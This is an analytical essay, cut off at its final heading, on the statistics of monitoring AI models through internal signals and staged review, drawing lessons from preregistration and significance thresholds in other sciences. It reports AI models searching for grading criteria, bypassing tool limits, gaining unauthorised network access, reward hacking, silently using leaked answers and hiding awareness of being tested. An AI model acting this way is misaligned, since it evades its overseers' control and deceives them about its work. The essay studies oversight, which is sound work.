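Anthropic and OpenAI already read internal signals on many transcripts, then put transcripts through several stages of review, ending with human reviewers. In the pipeline Anthropic used while training Claude Mythos Preview, this review took the place of a statistical correction.

### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The team listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by cheating). An automated program built pairs of contrasting texts, which the team used to find the features for each concept. The team also added features that had stood out to investigators reading individual transcripts.

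In the later stages of training, the team periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation on each one. They flagged a transcript for a feature if that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A program based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with an uninteresting cause, such as fiction. The team filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones.

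| Step | What adds false alarms | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | Several features may fit one concept, and investigators add more | A list of concepts written in advance, and a single layer |
| Scoring a transcript | Every token is another reading | A calibration set, if its scores are also maxima |
| Scoring many transcripts with many features | Each combination has its own 1 percent chance of a flag | Only the later review |
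| Sampling again during training | Each round brings new transcripts | Only the later review |
| Sorting and filtering | There are many ways to define a group or call it worrying | People read the worst groups |

The 99th-percentile rule does not adjust for the number of features. With 50 independent features, it would flag about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts, as calculated earlier. If investigators add a feature because they noticed it was very active on one transcript, a flag on that same transcript adds no evidence, though flags on transcripts sampled afterwards are fair evidence.

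Anthropic does not report how many features it monitored, how many transcripts it sampled or how many of them it flagged. Those counts would show whether there were more flags than expected by chance. With 50 features and 2,000 transcripts, 1,000 flags would be unremarkable, but 3,000 would mean that the new transcripts differ from the calibration set in some way. The number of flags that survived each stage of review would be even more useful.

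### What the flags led to

Anthropic describes three of the episodes the pipeline found and says there were many more. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. In another, the model got around the limits of its tools to run commands, and features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active.

Investigators used the features to decide where to look, but anyone who reads those two transcripts can see what the model did. The finding therefore needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many features Anthropic tested.

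The remaining episode depends much more on the feature. The model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. Anthropic was concerned because a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active at the time, which suggested that training might be teaching the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral ones. The number of features matters here because hundreds may be active on a token, and someone looking through them for an explanation has a good chance of finding one with a suitable label.

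A comparison within one transcript is more convincing. In a case from an earlier version of the model, a database search accidentally returned the answer to the model's task, and the model used it without saying so. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The task and the writing style were the same before and after, so they can't explain the change. But Anthropic chose the case after seeing it, and the text had also changed, because it now contained the answer.

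### Two measures of awareness

The pipeline's flags usually lead to something a person can check. It is harder to check whether a model represents a situation as a test when nothing in its writing shows it. Anthropic used two measures to look for this in transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, in which another model puts Claude into difficult situations.

The main measure was an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe a single token's activations in words. Anthropic warns that it can make up details. After removing transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring, the team applied the verbalizer at the punctuation mark just before each of the model's turns and graded the descriptions for signs of awareness. Using a fixed position was a good choice, because otherwise long turns would have had more chances to test positive than short ones.

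The results depend heavily on the unit:

- 7.6 percent of turns showed awareness, in most cases without the model mentioning it.
- 28.7 percent of separate conversations contained at least some unmentioned awareness.
- More than half of the full investigations, each of which can include several conversations, contained some.

At 7.6 percent per turn, four independent turns have a 27 percent chance of at least one positive, and nine have a 51 percent chance. The larger figures may therefore mostly reflect the number of turns, although Anthropic also points to open discussions of evaluation at the end of some investigations. Another 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous, and a more lenient grader could have more than doubled the 7.6 percent rate by counting them as positive.

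As a control, the team applied the verbalizer to 465 coding transcripts from Anthropic staff. Seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3 percent) tested positive. Even if all seven were false alarms, that rate would account for only about a thirtieth of the positives in the audits. But routine coding is very different from a scenario in which a model is about to be shut down, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes use. Real conversations about a crisis or an attempted crime would make a better control.

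The other measure was a probe built from the difference in average activations between prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that didn't. Anthropic found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. Anthropic presents four examples in which the verbalizer's output indicated awareness and the probe's score was in the top 5 percent, and has more confidence in these because the two measures agree.

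The two measures would sometimes flag the same turn even if they were unrelated. In 10,000 turns, the verbalizer would flag about 760 and the probe 500, and both would flag about 38 of the same turns by chance. If the flags had a correlation of 0.2, the overlap would be about 150 turns. The size of the overlap is therefore better evidence than a few examples from it.

Agreement between the probe and the verbalizer is also weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each one flags half of the turns with real awareness and 5 percent of the others. A flag from either one multiplies the odds of awareness by 10. If their errors are independent, flags from both multiply the odds by 100. But if the probe also flags half of the turns that the verbalizer wrongly flags, both will flag 2.5 percent of the turns without awareness and 25 percent of those with it. Flags from both then multiply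 the odds by only 10, the same as a flag from the verbalizer alone.

| Evidence, if 1 percent of turns have real awareness | Probability of awareness |
|---|---|
| One flag | 9% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 50% |
| Two flags, half of the errors shared | 9% |

The verbalizer and the probe read activations from the same model on the same transcripts, so both could react to artificial-sounding text. In one of the four examples, a user tries to buy weapons-grade uranium through a shopping assistant. The weak correlation between the two measures is slightly reassuring, since measures that shared most of their errors would probably agree more often, but it also means at least one of them detects awareness poorly.

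Anthropic treats disagreement between the two measures differently from agreement. In a training transcript in which the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer mentioned a grader on about 10 percent of tokens, but no autoencoder feature for grading was active. The team was inclined to trust the verbalizer because it mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. They may be right, but neighbouring tokens share information, so the mentions are not independent observations. And if agreement counts as confirmation while disagreement is attributed to a flaw in the autoencoder, the autoencoder can never provide evidence against the verbalizer.

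### Random directions as a control

A separate experiment tested whether representations of being evaluated affect behaviour. In an earlier version of the model, the team weakened three directions, which represented being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. To check whether simply disturbing the model could explain the increase, the team also weakened several control directions built from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Weakening these had smaller or nonsignificant effects.

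This comparison is sensible, but as with the random networks, the number of controls limits how small a p-value can be. With a Bonferroni correction for three directions and the four kinds of behaviour that Anthropic reports separately, a direction would have to beat 239 controls to be significant, and the team used only several.

### An investigator with many tools

The reviewer has more freedom in the measurements for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for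 three earlier models.

An investigator who can choose among many readings may keep looking until one fits, and nobody can count the tests in that search accurately enough to correct for them. The developer could instead calibrate the whole procedure by giving the same investigator ordinary work transcripts, or transcripts paired with readings from a different conversation, and measuring how often the judge still awards a 6.

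Comparing models avoids part of the problem, because a shared false-alarm rate cancels out of the difference. A rise from 36 to 43 percent is two standard errors with about 390 independent transcripts per model, and more are needed if many come from the same scenario. cheema finds the system card unclear about how common awareness is, and complains that there is little estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

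### Sampling what the probes did not flag

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic in successive stages: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also passes on a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes do not flag.

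That random sample makes it possible to estimate how much the probes miss. Each case found in it stands for 20, because every unflagged item had a one in 20 chance of selection:

estimated missed cases = cases found in the sample / 0.05

Suppose there are a million items. The probes flag 20,000, and reviewers confirm 150 of those as real problems. The random sample contains 49,000 of the other 980,000 items, and reviewers find three problems in it. That scales up to an estimated 60 missed cases, so the probes caught about 71 percent of all problems (150 out of 210). Because the sample contained only three problems, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 12 missed cases to 175, so the share caught could be anywhere from 46 to 93 percent.

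If the sample contained no problems, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the probes had missed fewer than 59 problems. The calculation is the same as the one for the smallest usable calibration set.

The estimate covers only problems that the reviewers can recognise. If they recognise 80 percent of them, the estimate of missed cases rises from 60 to 75. The random sample also adds a lot of reviewing. In this example, it supplies 49,000 of the 69,000 items reviewed, and the probes supply the other 20,000.

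In return, the developer gets data that nobody selected for high scores. It can estimate the full distribution of probe scores in current traffic by counting each flagged item once and each sampled item 20 times. It can then measure the probes' false-alarm rate on the items that reviewers judged harmless and check whether that rate has changed since the last calibration.

OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and uses red-teaming. Recorded incidents test whether the system catches known kinds of problems, and a random sample can reveal kinds that nobody had thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three approaches, alongside fixed sets of tests and adversarial audits.

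### When the behaviour is common

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that misbehaviour is rare, which is not true of reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts. For example, some models recalled a solution from memory after being told to work it out themselves.

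Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. It reports that probes detect the signal well, work far beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. To check what the direction represents, the team looked at the internet texts that activate it most. One describes computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast, and another describes an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information. These texts support the label, but they also show that the direction can be very active when a model is only reading about cheating. Anthropic had to filter out this sort of false alarm.

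At the same false-alarm rate, a smaller share of flags are wrong when the behaviour is common. For example, a probe might catch 80 percent of hacks and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest attempts (invented figures).

| Share of attempts that involve hacking | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 96% | 0.3% |

At the rates of reward hacking Goodfire observed, almost any flag is worth believing. A developer that tuned a monitor on reward hacking and then used it to detect something much rarer could badly overestimate how reliable its flags are.

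When misbehaviour is common, it can also contaminate the calibration set of a percentile rule like Anthropic's. If half of the attempts in that set are hacks, a threshold at the 99th percentile catches at most 2 percent of similar hacks, even if every flag is correct.

Goodfire proposes using its probes to pause runs while a hack is in progress, and to find broken tasks that encourage cheating so that developers can fix them before further training. Stopping one agent's attempt by mistake wastes little, so a flag can reasonably trigger an automatic pause even without correction for multiple comparisons.

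### Whether review can replace correction

The argument for staged review is that the first threshold can be loose because a flag doesn't oblige anyone to act. A loose threshold catches more real problems, and later reviewers remove the false alarms by looking at what the model did. As in Benjamini and Hochberg's example of screening for new drugs, some false leads are acceptable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large review of this kind. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and a fourth was found in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had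 Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first stage of that search read text rather than activations, but the statistical problem is the same. That stage passed on 1.9 percent of the transcripts. If Claude had then wrongly rated one harmless transcript in 10,000 as serious, the result would have been about 920 false reports. Evidently a later stage can reduce the number to one that people can handle.

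The number of incidents that a search like this might miss is harder to estimate. The scan found all four known incidents, but at 95 percent confidence that result is consistent with a chance as low as 47 percent of finding each one (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The four were also easier to find than an unknown incident might be, because they all had the cause that the scan was looking for. A random sample helps less when problems are this rare. If Anthropic checked a million of the transcripts that the first stage had set aside and found no incidents, the rest could still contain about 1,400.

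Multiple comparisons still affect staged review because each stage is another test. The final false-alarm rate is the product of the rates at each stage, with each rate measured on the harmless transcripts that all earlier stages flagged. In the developer's example, chance alone flags 31,600 clean transcripts over the whole run. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent on harmless work in tests of a monitor based on a Claude model that reads transcripts. A reviewer with that rate would leave 632 transcripts flagged, and a second with the same rate and independent errors would leave 13. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first one's mistakes, which is a real possibility when both are language models reading the same text, 316 would remain.

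To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run to 5 percent, the reviewers together could wrongly confirm at most about 1.6 in a million of those flagged transcripts. A statistical correction makes this kind of error rate explicit, while staged review has one even if nobody has measured it.

The defence therefore holds for findings that reviewers can confirm from the model's actions. It is weaker when the finding is a reading of the model's internals, as with unmentioned awareness or the guilt feature, because the later stages have no separate evidence to check it against. Even careful review of individual transcripts also can't show that worrying features have become more common during training, which requires counts and a comparison with chance.

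### If a flag set off a commitment

If a developer attached the invented commitment to Anthropic's current pipeline, training would pause whenever a feature passed the 99th percentile. Even a clean model would trigger a pause almost immediately, so the developer would have to move the trigger to the end of the review and pause only for findings that people had confirmed.

That commitment would change the purpose of the review. At present, nobody at the company loses anything when a group of transcripts turns out to be worrying. With the commitment, each decision that a group is uninteresting would also be a decision to keep training. Even honest reviewers could give the benefit of the doubt more often when an expensive run depended on their decision. Any feature that investigators added halfway through would be another way to stop training, so it would need a share of the error budget.

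A feature may not represent the same thing throughout the run. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during the later stages of training. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, often because it refused to continue. A high reading could therefore accompany either a refusal or a violation. An automatic trigger can't distinguish the two, although reviewers can by reading the transcript.

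Anthropic makes its own decisions about risk by weighing arguments rather than by automatic trigger. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely. Four claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received and their alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. People weighing an argument of this kind can give a doubtful signal a little weight, whereas a trigger has to count it fully or ignore it.

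A commitment could still use staged review by attaching different consequences to different stages. A flag would require the developer to complete a review by a deadline, and a confirmed finding would require it to pause training. The deadline can be short. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before it allowed widespread internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview.

To claim a 5 percent limit on false pauses, the developer would have to test the complete process, including the human reviewers, on transcripts it had good reason to believe were clean. For a run of 80,000 transcripts, it would have to test about 4.8 million such transcripts and get no confirmed findings. The automated stages could handle that many, since Anthropic's incident search covered a hundred times more, but someone would still have to establish that the transcripts were clean.

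Missed problems are easier to measure. The developer could apply OpenAI's random sampling to the groups its reviewers discard. It would give 5 percent of those transcripts to people who have no stake in the training run and don't know which transcripts had been discarded. If they found ten real problems, the reviewers would have discarded about 200 in total.

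## What happened in sciences that faced the same problem

Researchers in medicine, psychology, physics and genetics have all had many results to choose from and reasons to prefer some over others. The main response in medicine and psychology was to ask researchers to name their tests in advance, while physicists and geneticists demanded much stronger evidence.

### Medicine: naming the outcome first

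A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure, artery width and many other outcomes. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can pick whichever improved most. To prevent this, they must declare a trial's main outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry created by a 1997 US law.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the same US institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8 percent) found a benefit.

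In 12 of those 25 later trials, some other cardiovascular measure improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before registration.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60 percent before, 64 percent after), so a shift to comparing new drugs with effective treatments is unlikely to explain it. Drug companies contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Better routine care could have left less for a new drug to improve, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The institute also became more involved in running its trials.

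A change in the type of outcome measured doesn't explain the fall either. About half of the earlier trials mainly measured something like blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can often improve without preventing any deaths, while only four of the later trials did. But among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables whose main outcome was illness or death, the number finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

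Registration is therefore a plausible cause, but the study can't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Twelve of the 25 registered trials were first funded before the 1997 law, so they can't have registered at the outset. And 8 percent is low even for big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

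### Psychology: accepting papers before the results

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results, so the authors gain nothing by searching for a positive result, and the editors can't reject the paper for a negative one. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

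The 96 percent success rate is too high to be unbiased. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect would produce positive results only 80 percent of the time. With the same chance of detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a 44 percent success rate would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true.

The two groups of papers may test different kinds of hypotheses, because researchers might use registered reports for risky ideas or to recheck findings they already doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. But matching papers doesn't guarantee that their hypotheses were equally likely to be true.

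Repeating a published study avoids this problem because the hypothesis stays the same. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*. A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), retested 274 positive claims.

| Comparison | Positive in ordinary papers | Positive in the comparison | Same hypotheses? |
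|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary papers and registered reports | 96% | 44% | No |
| 100 psychology studies and their repeats | 97% | 36% | Yes |
| 274 positive claims and their repeats | 100% (by selection) | 55% | Yes |

Different hypotheses therefore can't fully explain the excess of positive results. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was a false alarm, because the effect may be real but smaller than first reported. In the larger project, the typical repeat had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so bad luck would explain few of the failures.

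Preregistration without a journal's advance acceptance may do less to reduce false positives. van Assen, Bakker and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered ones. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, which detect more real effects, and this could have hidden a drop in false positives. Journals could also still choose which studies to publish after seeing the results. An earlier comparison that van Assen and colleagues cite, which included some registered reports, found 64 percent positive results with preregistration and 79 percent without.

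### Particle physics: five standard deviations

Physicists usually require an excess of five standard deviations before claiming a new particle. Grosso and colleagues trace the argument for this rule to a 1968 survey by Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce about 135 bumps of three standard deviations and three bumps of four every year, but one of five only every 35 years. Rosenfeld was correcting for the look-elsewhere effect across the whole field, at a time when nobody could calculate it for a single search.

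Physicists were also poor at recognising chance patterns by eye. A program called GAME hid a researcher's real graph among a hundred graphs simulated with no particle present. The first researcher to use it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one. A developer could test its reviewers in the same way, by hiding flagged transcripts among ordinary ones.

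*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives further reasons for the rule. Many effects of three or four standard deviations have disappeared with more data, and some claims are so implausible that they need exceptional evidence. Physicists may also underestimate the errors in their measurements. If the dominant error is twice as large as they think, a result of five standard deviations is really one of 2.5, which chance produces about 20,000 times as often.

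Lyons nevertheless argues against a single threshold, because these problems vary so much between experiments. He suggests three standard deviations for a process that established theory predicts, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Both figures assume researchers have already made some correction for the look-elsewhere effect.

### The particle that disappeared

In 2015, the ATLAS and CMS detectors at the Large Hadron Collider recorded more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations. If there were no new particle, an excess at least this strong would appear at that particular mass and width with a probability of about 1 in 21,000. The team then repeated the whole search, over the same range of masses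 and widths, on simulated data without a new particle. The probability of an excess at least this strong anywhere in that range was about 1 in 56, a global significance of 2.1 standard deviations. The trial factor, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, was therefore about 370.

*LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) gives the corresponding figures for CMS. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) reports the results after CMS added new data.

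| Data | Local significance near 750 GeV | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| CMS, 2015 | 2.8 to 2.9 | Below 1 |
| CMS, 2012 and 2015 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| CMS, 2015 and 2016 | 0.8 | Not given |

Some theorists were convinced early. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) combined the two experiments and called the excess "strong evidence for new physics". This reasoning had some basis, because once ATLAS had found a bump at one mass, a bump at the same mass in the CMS data needed much less correction for the look-elsewhere effect. But a wide bump fitted the ATLAS data best and a narrow one fitted the CMS data best, so the agreement was weaker than it looked.

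The local significance also depended on an assumption about the background. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2 Diphoton Data*, fitted a more flexible curve to the ordinary photon pairs, and the excess fell from 3.9 to 2 standard deviations before any correction for the search. They argued that lower-energy data had almost entirely determined the ATLAS curve, so it fitted poorly around 750 GeV. A developer runs the same risk when it uses the bulk of its clean scores to estimate how often extreme ones occur.

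In 2016, CMS collected about four times as much data as in 2015. The team fixed its rules for selecting photon pairs before looking at the data in the mass range it was searching, and found no excess near 750 GeV. The largest bump was now near 620 GeV, at 2.4 to 2.7 standard deviations locally and less than one globally. ATLAS didn't confirm its earlier excess either, according to *High mass searches in CMS and ATLAS* (2017).

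The five-sigma rule worked here, since neither experiment had claimed a discovery. For future searches that look for anything unusual, Grosso and colleagues recommend two stages. A global significance of three standard deviations would justify a follow-up, but a discovery would require five in fresh data, with the hypothesis stated beforehand. They would also apply the five-sigma rule to global significance, whereas physicists now apply it to local significance.

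A global significance is reliable only if the researchers' account of what they tried is complete. A disputed claim about a particle near 151 GeV used a trial factor of 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar with Mass around 151 GeV"* (2021) calculated about 12 instead, but pointed out that even this couldn't account for choices the original team might have made after seeing the data, since nobody outside the team knew its analysis plan.

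### Genetics: one threshold for everyone

A genome-wide association study tests a huge number of genetic variants for a link to a disease. Its usual threshold is a p-value of 5 in 100 million, which is the Bonferroni correction for a million independent tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005

*Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits the threshold to Risch and Merikangas. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* shows how a count of actual variants gives nearly the same number. An international project had estimated that, in people of European descent, testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters was equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 independent tests.

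The number of independent tests depends on the population and the variants studied. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* counted 431,896 in its data. *Variants in the FTO and CDKAL1 loci have recessive effects*, a study of 120,000 British people that included much rarer variants, counted about 15 million. Although the second count is 35 times the first, the threshold rises only from about 5.3 to 5.9 standard errors. A shared threshold can therefore be useful even if it is based on a rough count.

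Before genome-wide studies, geneticists usually tested a few "candidate genes" they already suspected, often in small samples and at the ordinary 5 percent level. Many of their findings failed to replicate. Suppose only one in 1,000 candidate variants affected a disease, and a study had a 50 percent chance of detecting it. Then 1,000 tests would produce, on average, about 50 false findings and half a true one, so 99 percent of the findings would be false. At the genome-wide threshold, only about one finding in 200 would be false, even if the chance of detecting a real effect fell to 1 percent.

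Genome-wide findings have replicated far more reliably, partly because of the stricter threshold and partly because geneticists moved to much larger samples and began checking their findings in new groups of people. Such checks don't need the genome-wide threshold. When the British study tested 72 variants that earlier work had linked to body weight, it corrected for 72 tests instead of 15 million, which made the threshold about 200,000 times looser.

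### How monitoring a model differs

A developer can often get fresh data much more easily than these researchers could, by loading a saved checkpoint and generating 2,000 new transcripts. CMS had to wait for another year of collisions. In the earlier example, a clean model would produce nearly three counts of 35 or more flags by chance over the whole run. If the developer pauses only when the same feature reaches 35 again on fresh transcripts from the same checkpoint, the chance of a false pause in the whole run is about 0.4 percent (2,000 × 0.0014²).

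Testing on fresh transcripts can rule out false alarms caused by chance, but those with a lasting cause, such as a badly set threshold, can recur. The 750 GeV bump in particle physics disappeared with more data because it was a statistical fluctuation. A bump caused by an error in the background curve could have persisted.

Monitoring also has no standard count of independent tests like the geneticists' one million. People in a population share much of their genetic structure, so one project could count independent variants for everybody. Each language model has its own activations, and each autoencoder divides them into different features. If the developer's 40 checkpoints were nearly identical, its 4 million readings would be equivalent to only 100,000 independent tests. Correcting for 100,000 tests instead of 4 million would raise the chance of detecting a deceptive transcript in the earlier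 example from 6 to 19 percent. A developer and an outside critic could easily disagree about which number of tests to correct for.

Training also changes the model between one checkpoint and the next, whereas a proton behaves the same way in 2016 as in 2015 and a patient's inherited variants don't change during a study. A repeat on the saved checkpoint is a fair test of that checkpoint, but a failed repeat on a later one could mean either that the first result was a fluke or that the model has changed.

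The most important difference is that an AI developer has a reason to select negative results, because a positive one means stopping an expensive training run. In psychology and drug trials, a positive result brings a publication or a product to sell, so registration mainly has to stop researchers from selecting positive results. Suppose a developer has ten independent signals, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting a deceptive model. There is an 89 percent chance that at least one will miss the deception, and if the developer can decide afterwards which signal was the main one, it can choose one that missed.

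Very strict thresholds are also safer in physics than in misalignment detection. Grosso and colleagues explain that physicists accept weaker evidence, usually 95 percent confidence, for ruling a particle out, because a particle ruled out by mistake can still be found later. A developer that misses deception may release the model before anyone looks again. A threshold of five standard deviations would protect the training run from false alarms but leave users poorly protected from deception that the tests missed.

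When a search finds nothing, physicists publish how large a signal it could have missed, as CMS did for a wide range of masses in 2016. The same practice would help developers. Suppose a developer corrects for all 100,000 readings at one checkpoint and gets no alarm. If each deceptive transcript has a 19 percent chance of detection, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 15 of the 2,000 transcripts were deceptive.

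## Deciding in advance which signals count

AI developers could use the safety frameworks they already publish to name their tests for misalignment in advance, as researchers in medicine and psychology do when they register studies. In these frameworks, developers promise to act if a model becomes too dangerous. So far the frameworks contain very little about internal signals.

### Internal signals in current frameworks

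The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific safeguards at each one. Twelve companies have since published a safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found that every policy in its original comparison used thresholds for what a model can do. The policies deal less directly with what a model is inclined to do.

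Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has a category for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The company promises to describe its models' "capabilities and propensities" and its monitoring in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy includes interpretability only as part of the company's alignment assessments, and it specifies no probe, feature or false-alarm rate. Anthropic also promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. People have to judge whether the argument is strong enough.

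Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) covers misalignment under a capability level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches that level when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk and may consider the model's alignment propensities.

For its more severe capability levels, Google also sets alert thresholds as early warnings. If a model reaches one, but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous capability is still distant, its response "may include updating the alert threshold". Google can therefore change a threshold after a model has reached it, which can be reasonable if the threshold was badly placed.

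OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is also organised around capabilities. A LessWrong review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises the framework's sections on safeguards for mostly giving no level of assurance. It adds that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

A newer OpenAI document, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), comes much closer to the invented trigger. It describes staged monitoring that starts with classifiers reading a model's activations during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

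So a reading of the model's internals can already start a process that ends in a pause, and doubtful cases count in favour of pausing. But the pause depends on the assessment of the model's actions in later stages, and it stops one activity rather than the whole training run. OpenAI gives no threshold for the classifiers and no false-alarm rate for the system.

OpenAI's rules are still changing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers loss of control, safety incident handling and amendments to the framework itself. In September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it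 was working on a framework to codify this. A list of signals and thresholds would fit well in such documentation.

### Choices nobody sees

Without a list of signals made in advance, an outsider can't tell how many ways of reading the data a developer tried. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated a researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, add a few participants, adjust for sex and drop one of three conditions. Each choice is common and looks harmless, but together they raised the rate of significant results in pure noise from 5 percent to 61 percent.

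Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one test, in good faith, if they would have run a different one had the data come out differently. They called this the garden of forking paths.

Suppose a signal counts as raised if it flags at least 54 of 2,000 transcripts, and consider two analysts.

- One is worried about the model and sees 45 flags, which is too few. But 18 of them come from the 500 coding tasks, where sabotage would do the most damage. Tested alone, 18 flags in 500 would be significant at the same level.
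- The other is under pressure to finish the run and sees 58 flags, which is enough. But seven of them come from 100 short stories, and everyone knows that fiction causes false alarms. Without the stories there are 51 flags in 1,900 transcripts, one short of the number needed.

Both analysts can defend what they did, but the first would have left the coding tasks alone if the count had been 60, and the second would not have thought of removing the stories if it had been 50. In an AI company, analysts can be pressed toward either result, because some staff want evidence of danger and others want the model released.

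### What a registration would contain

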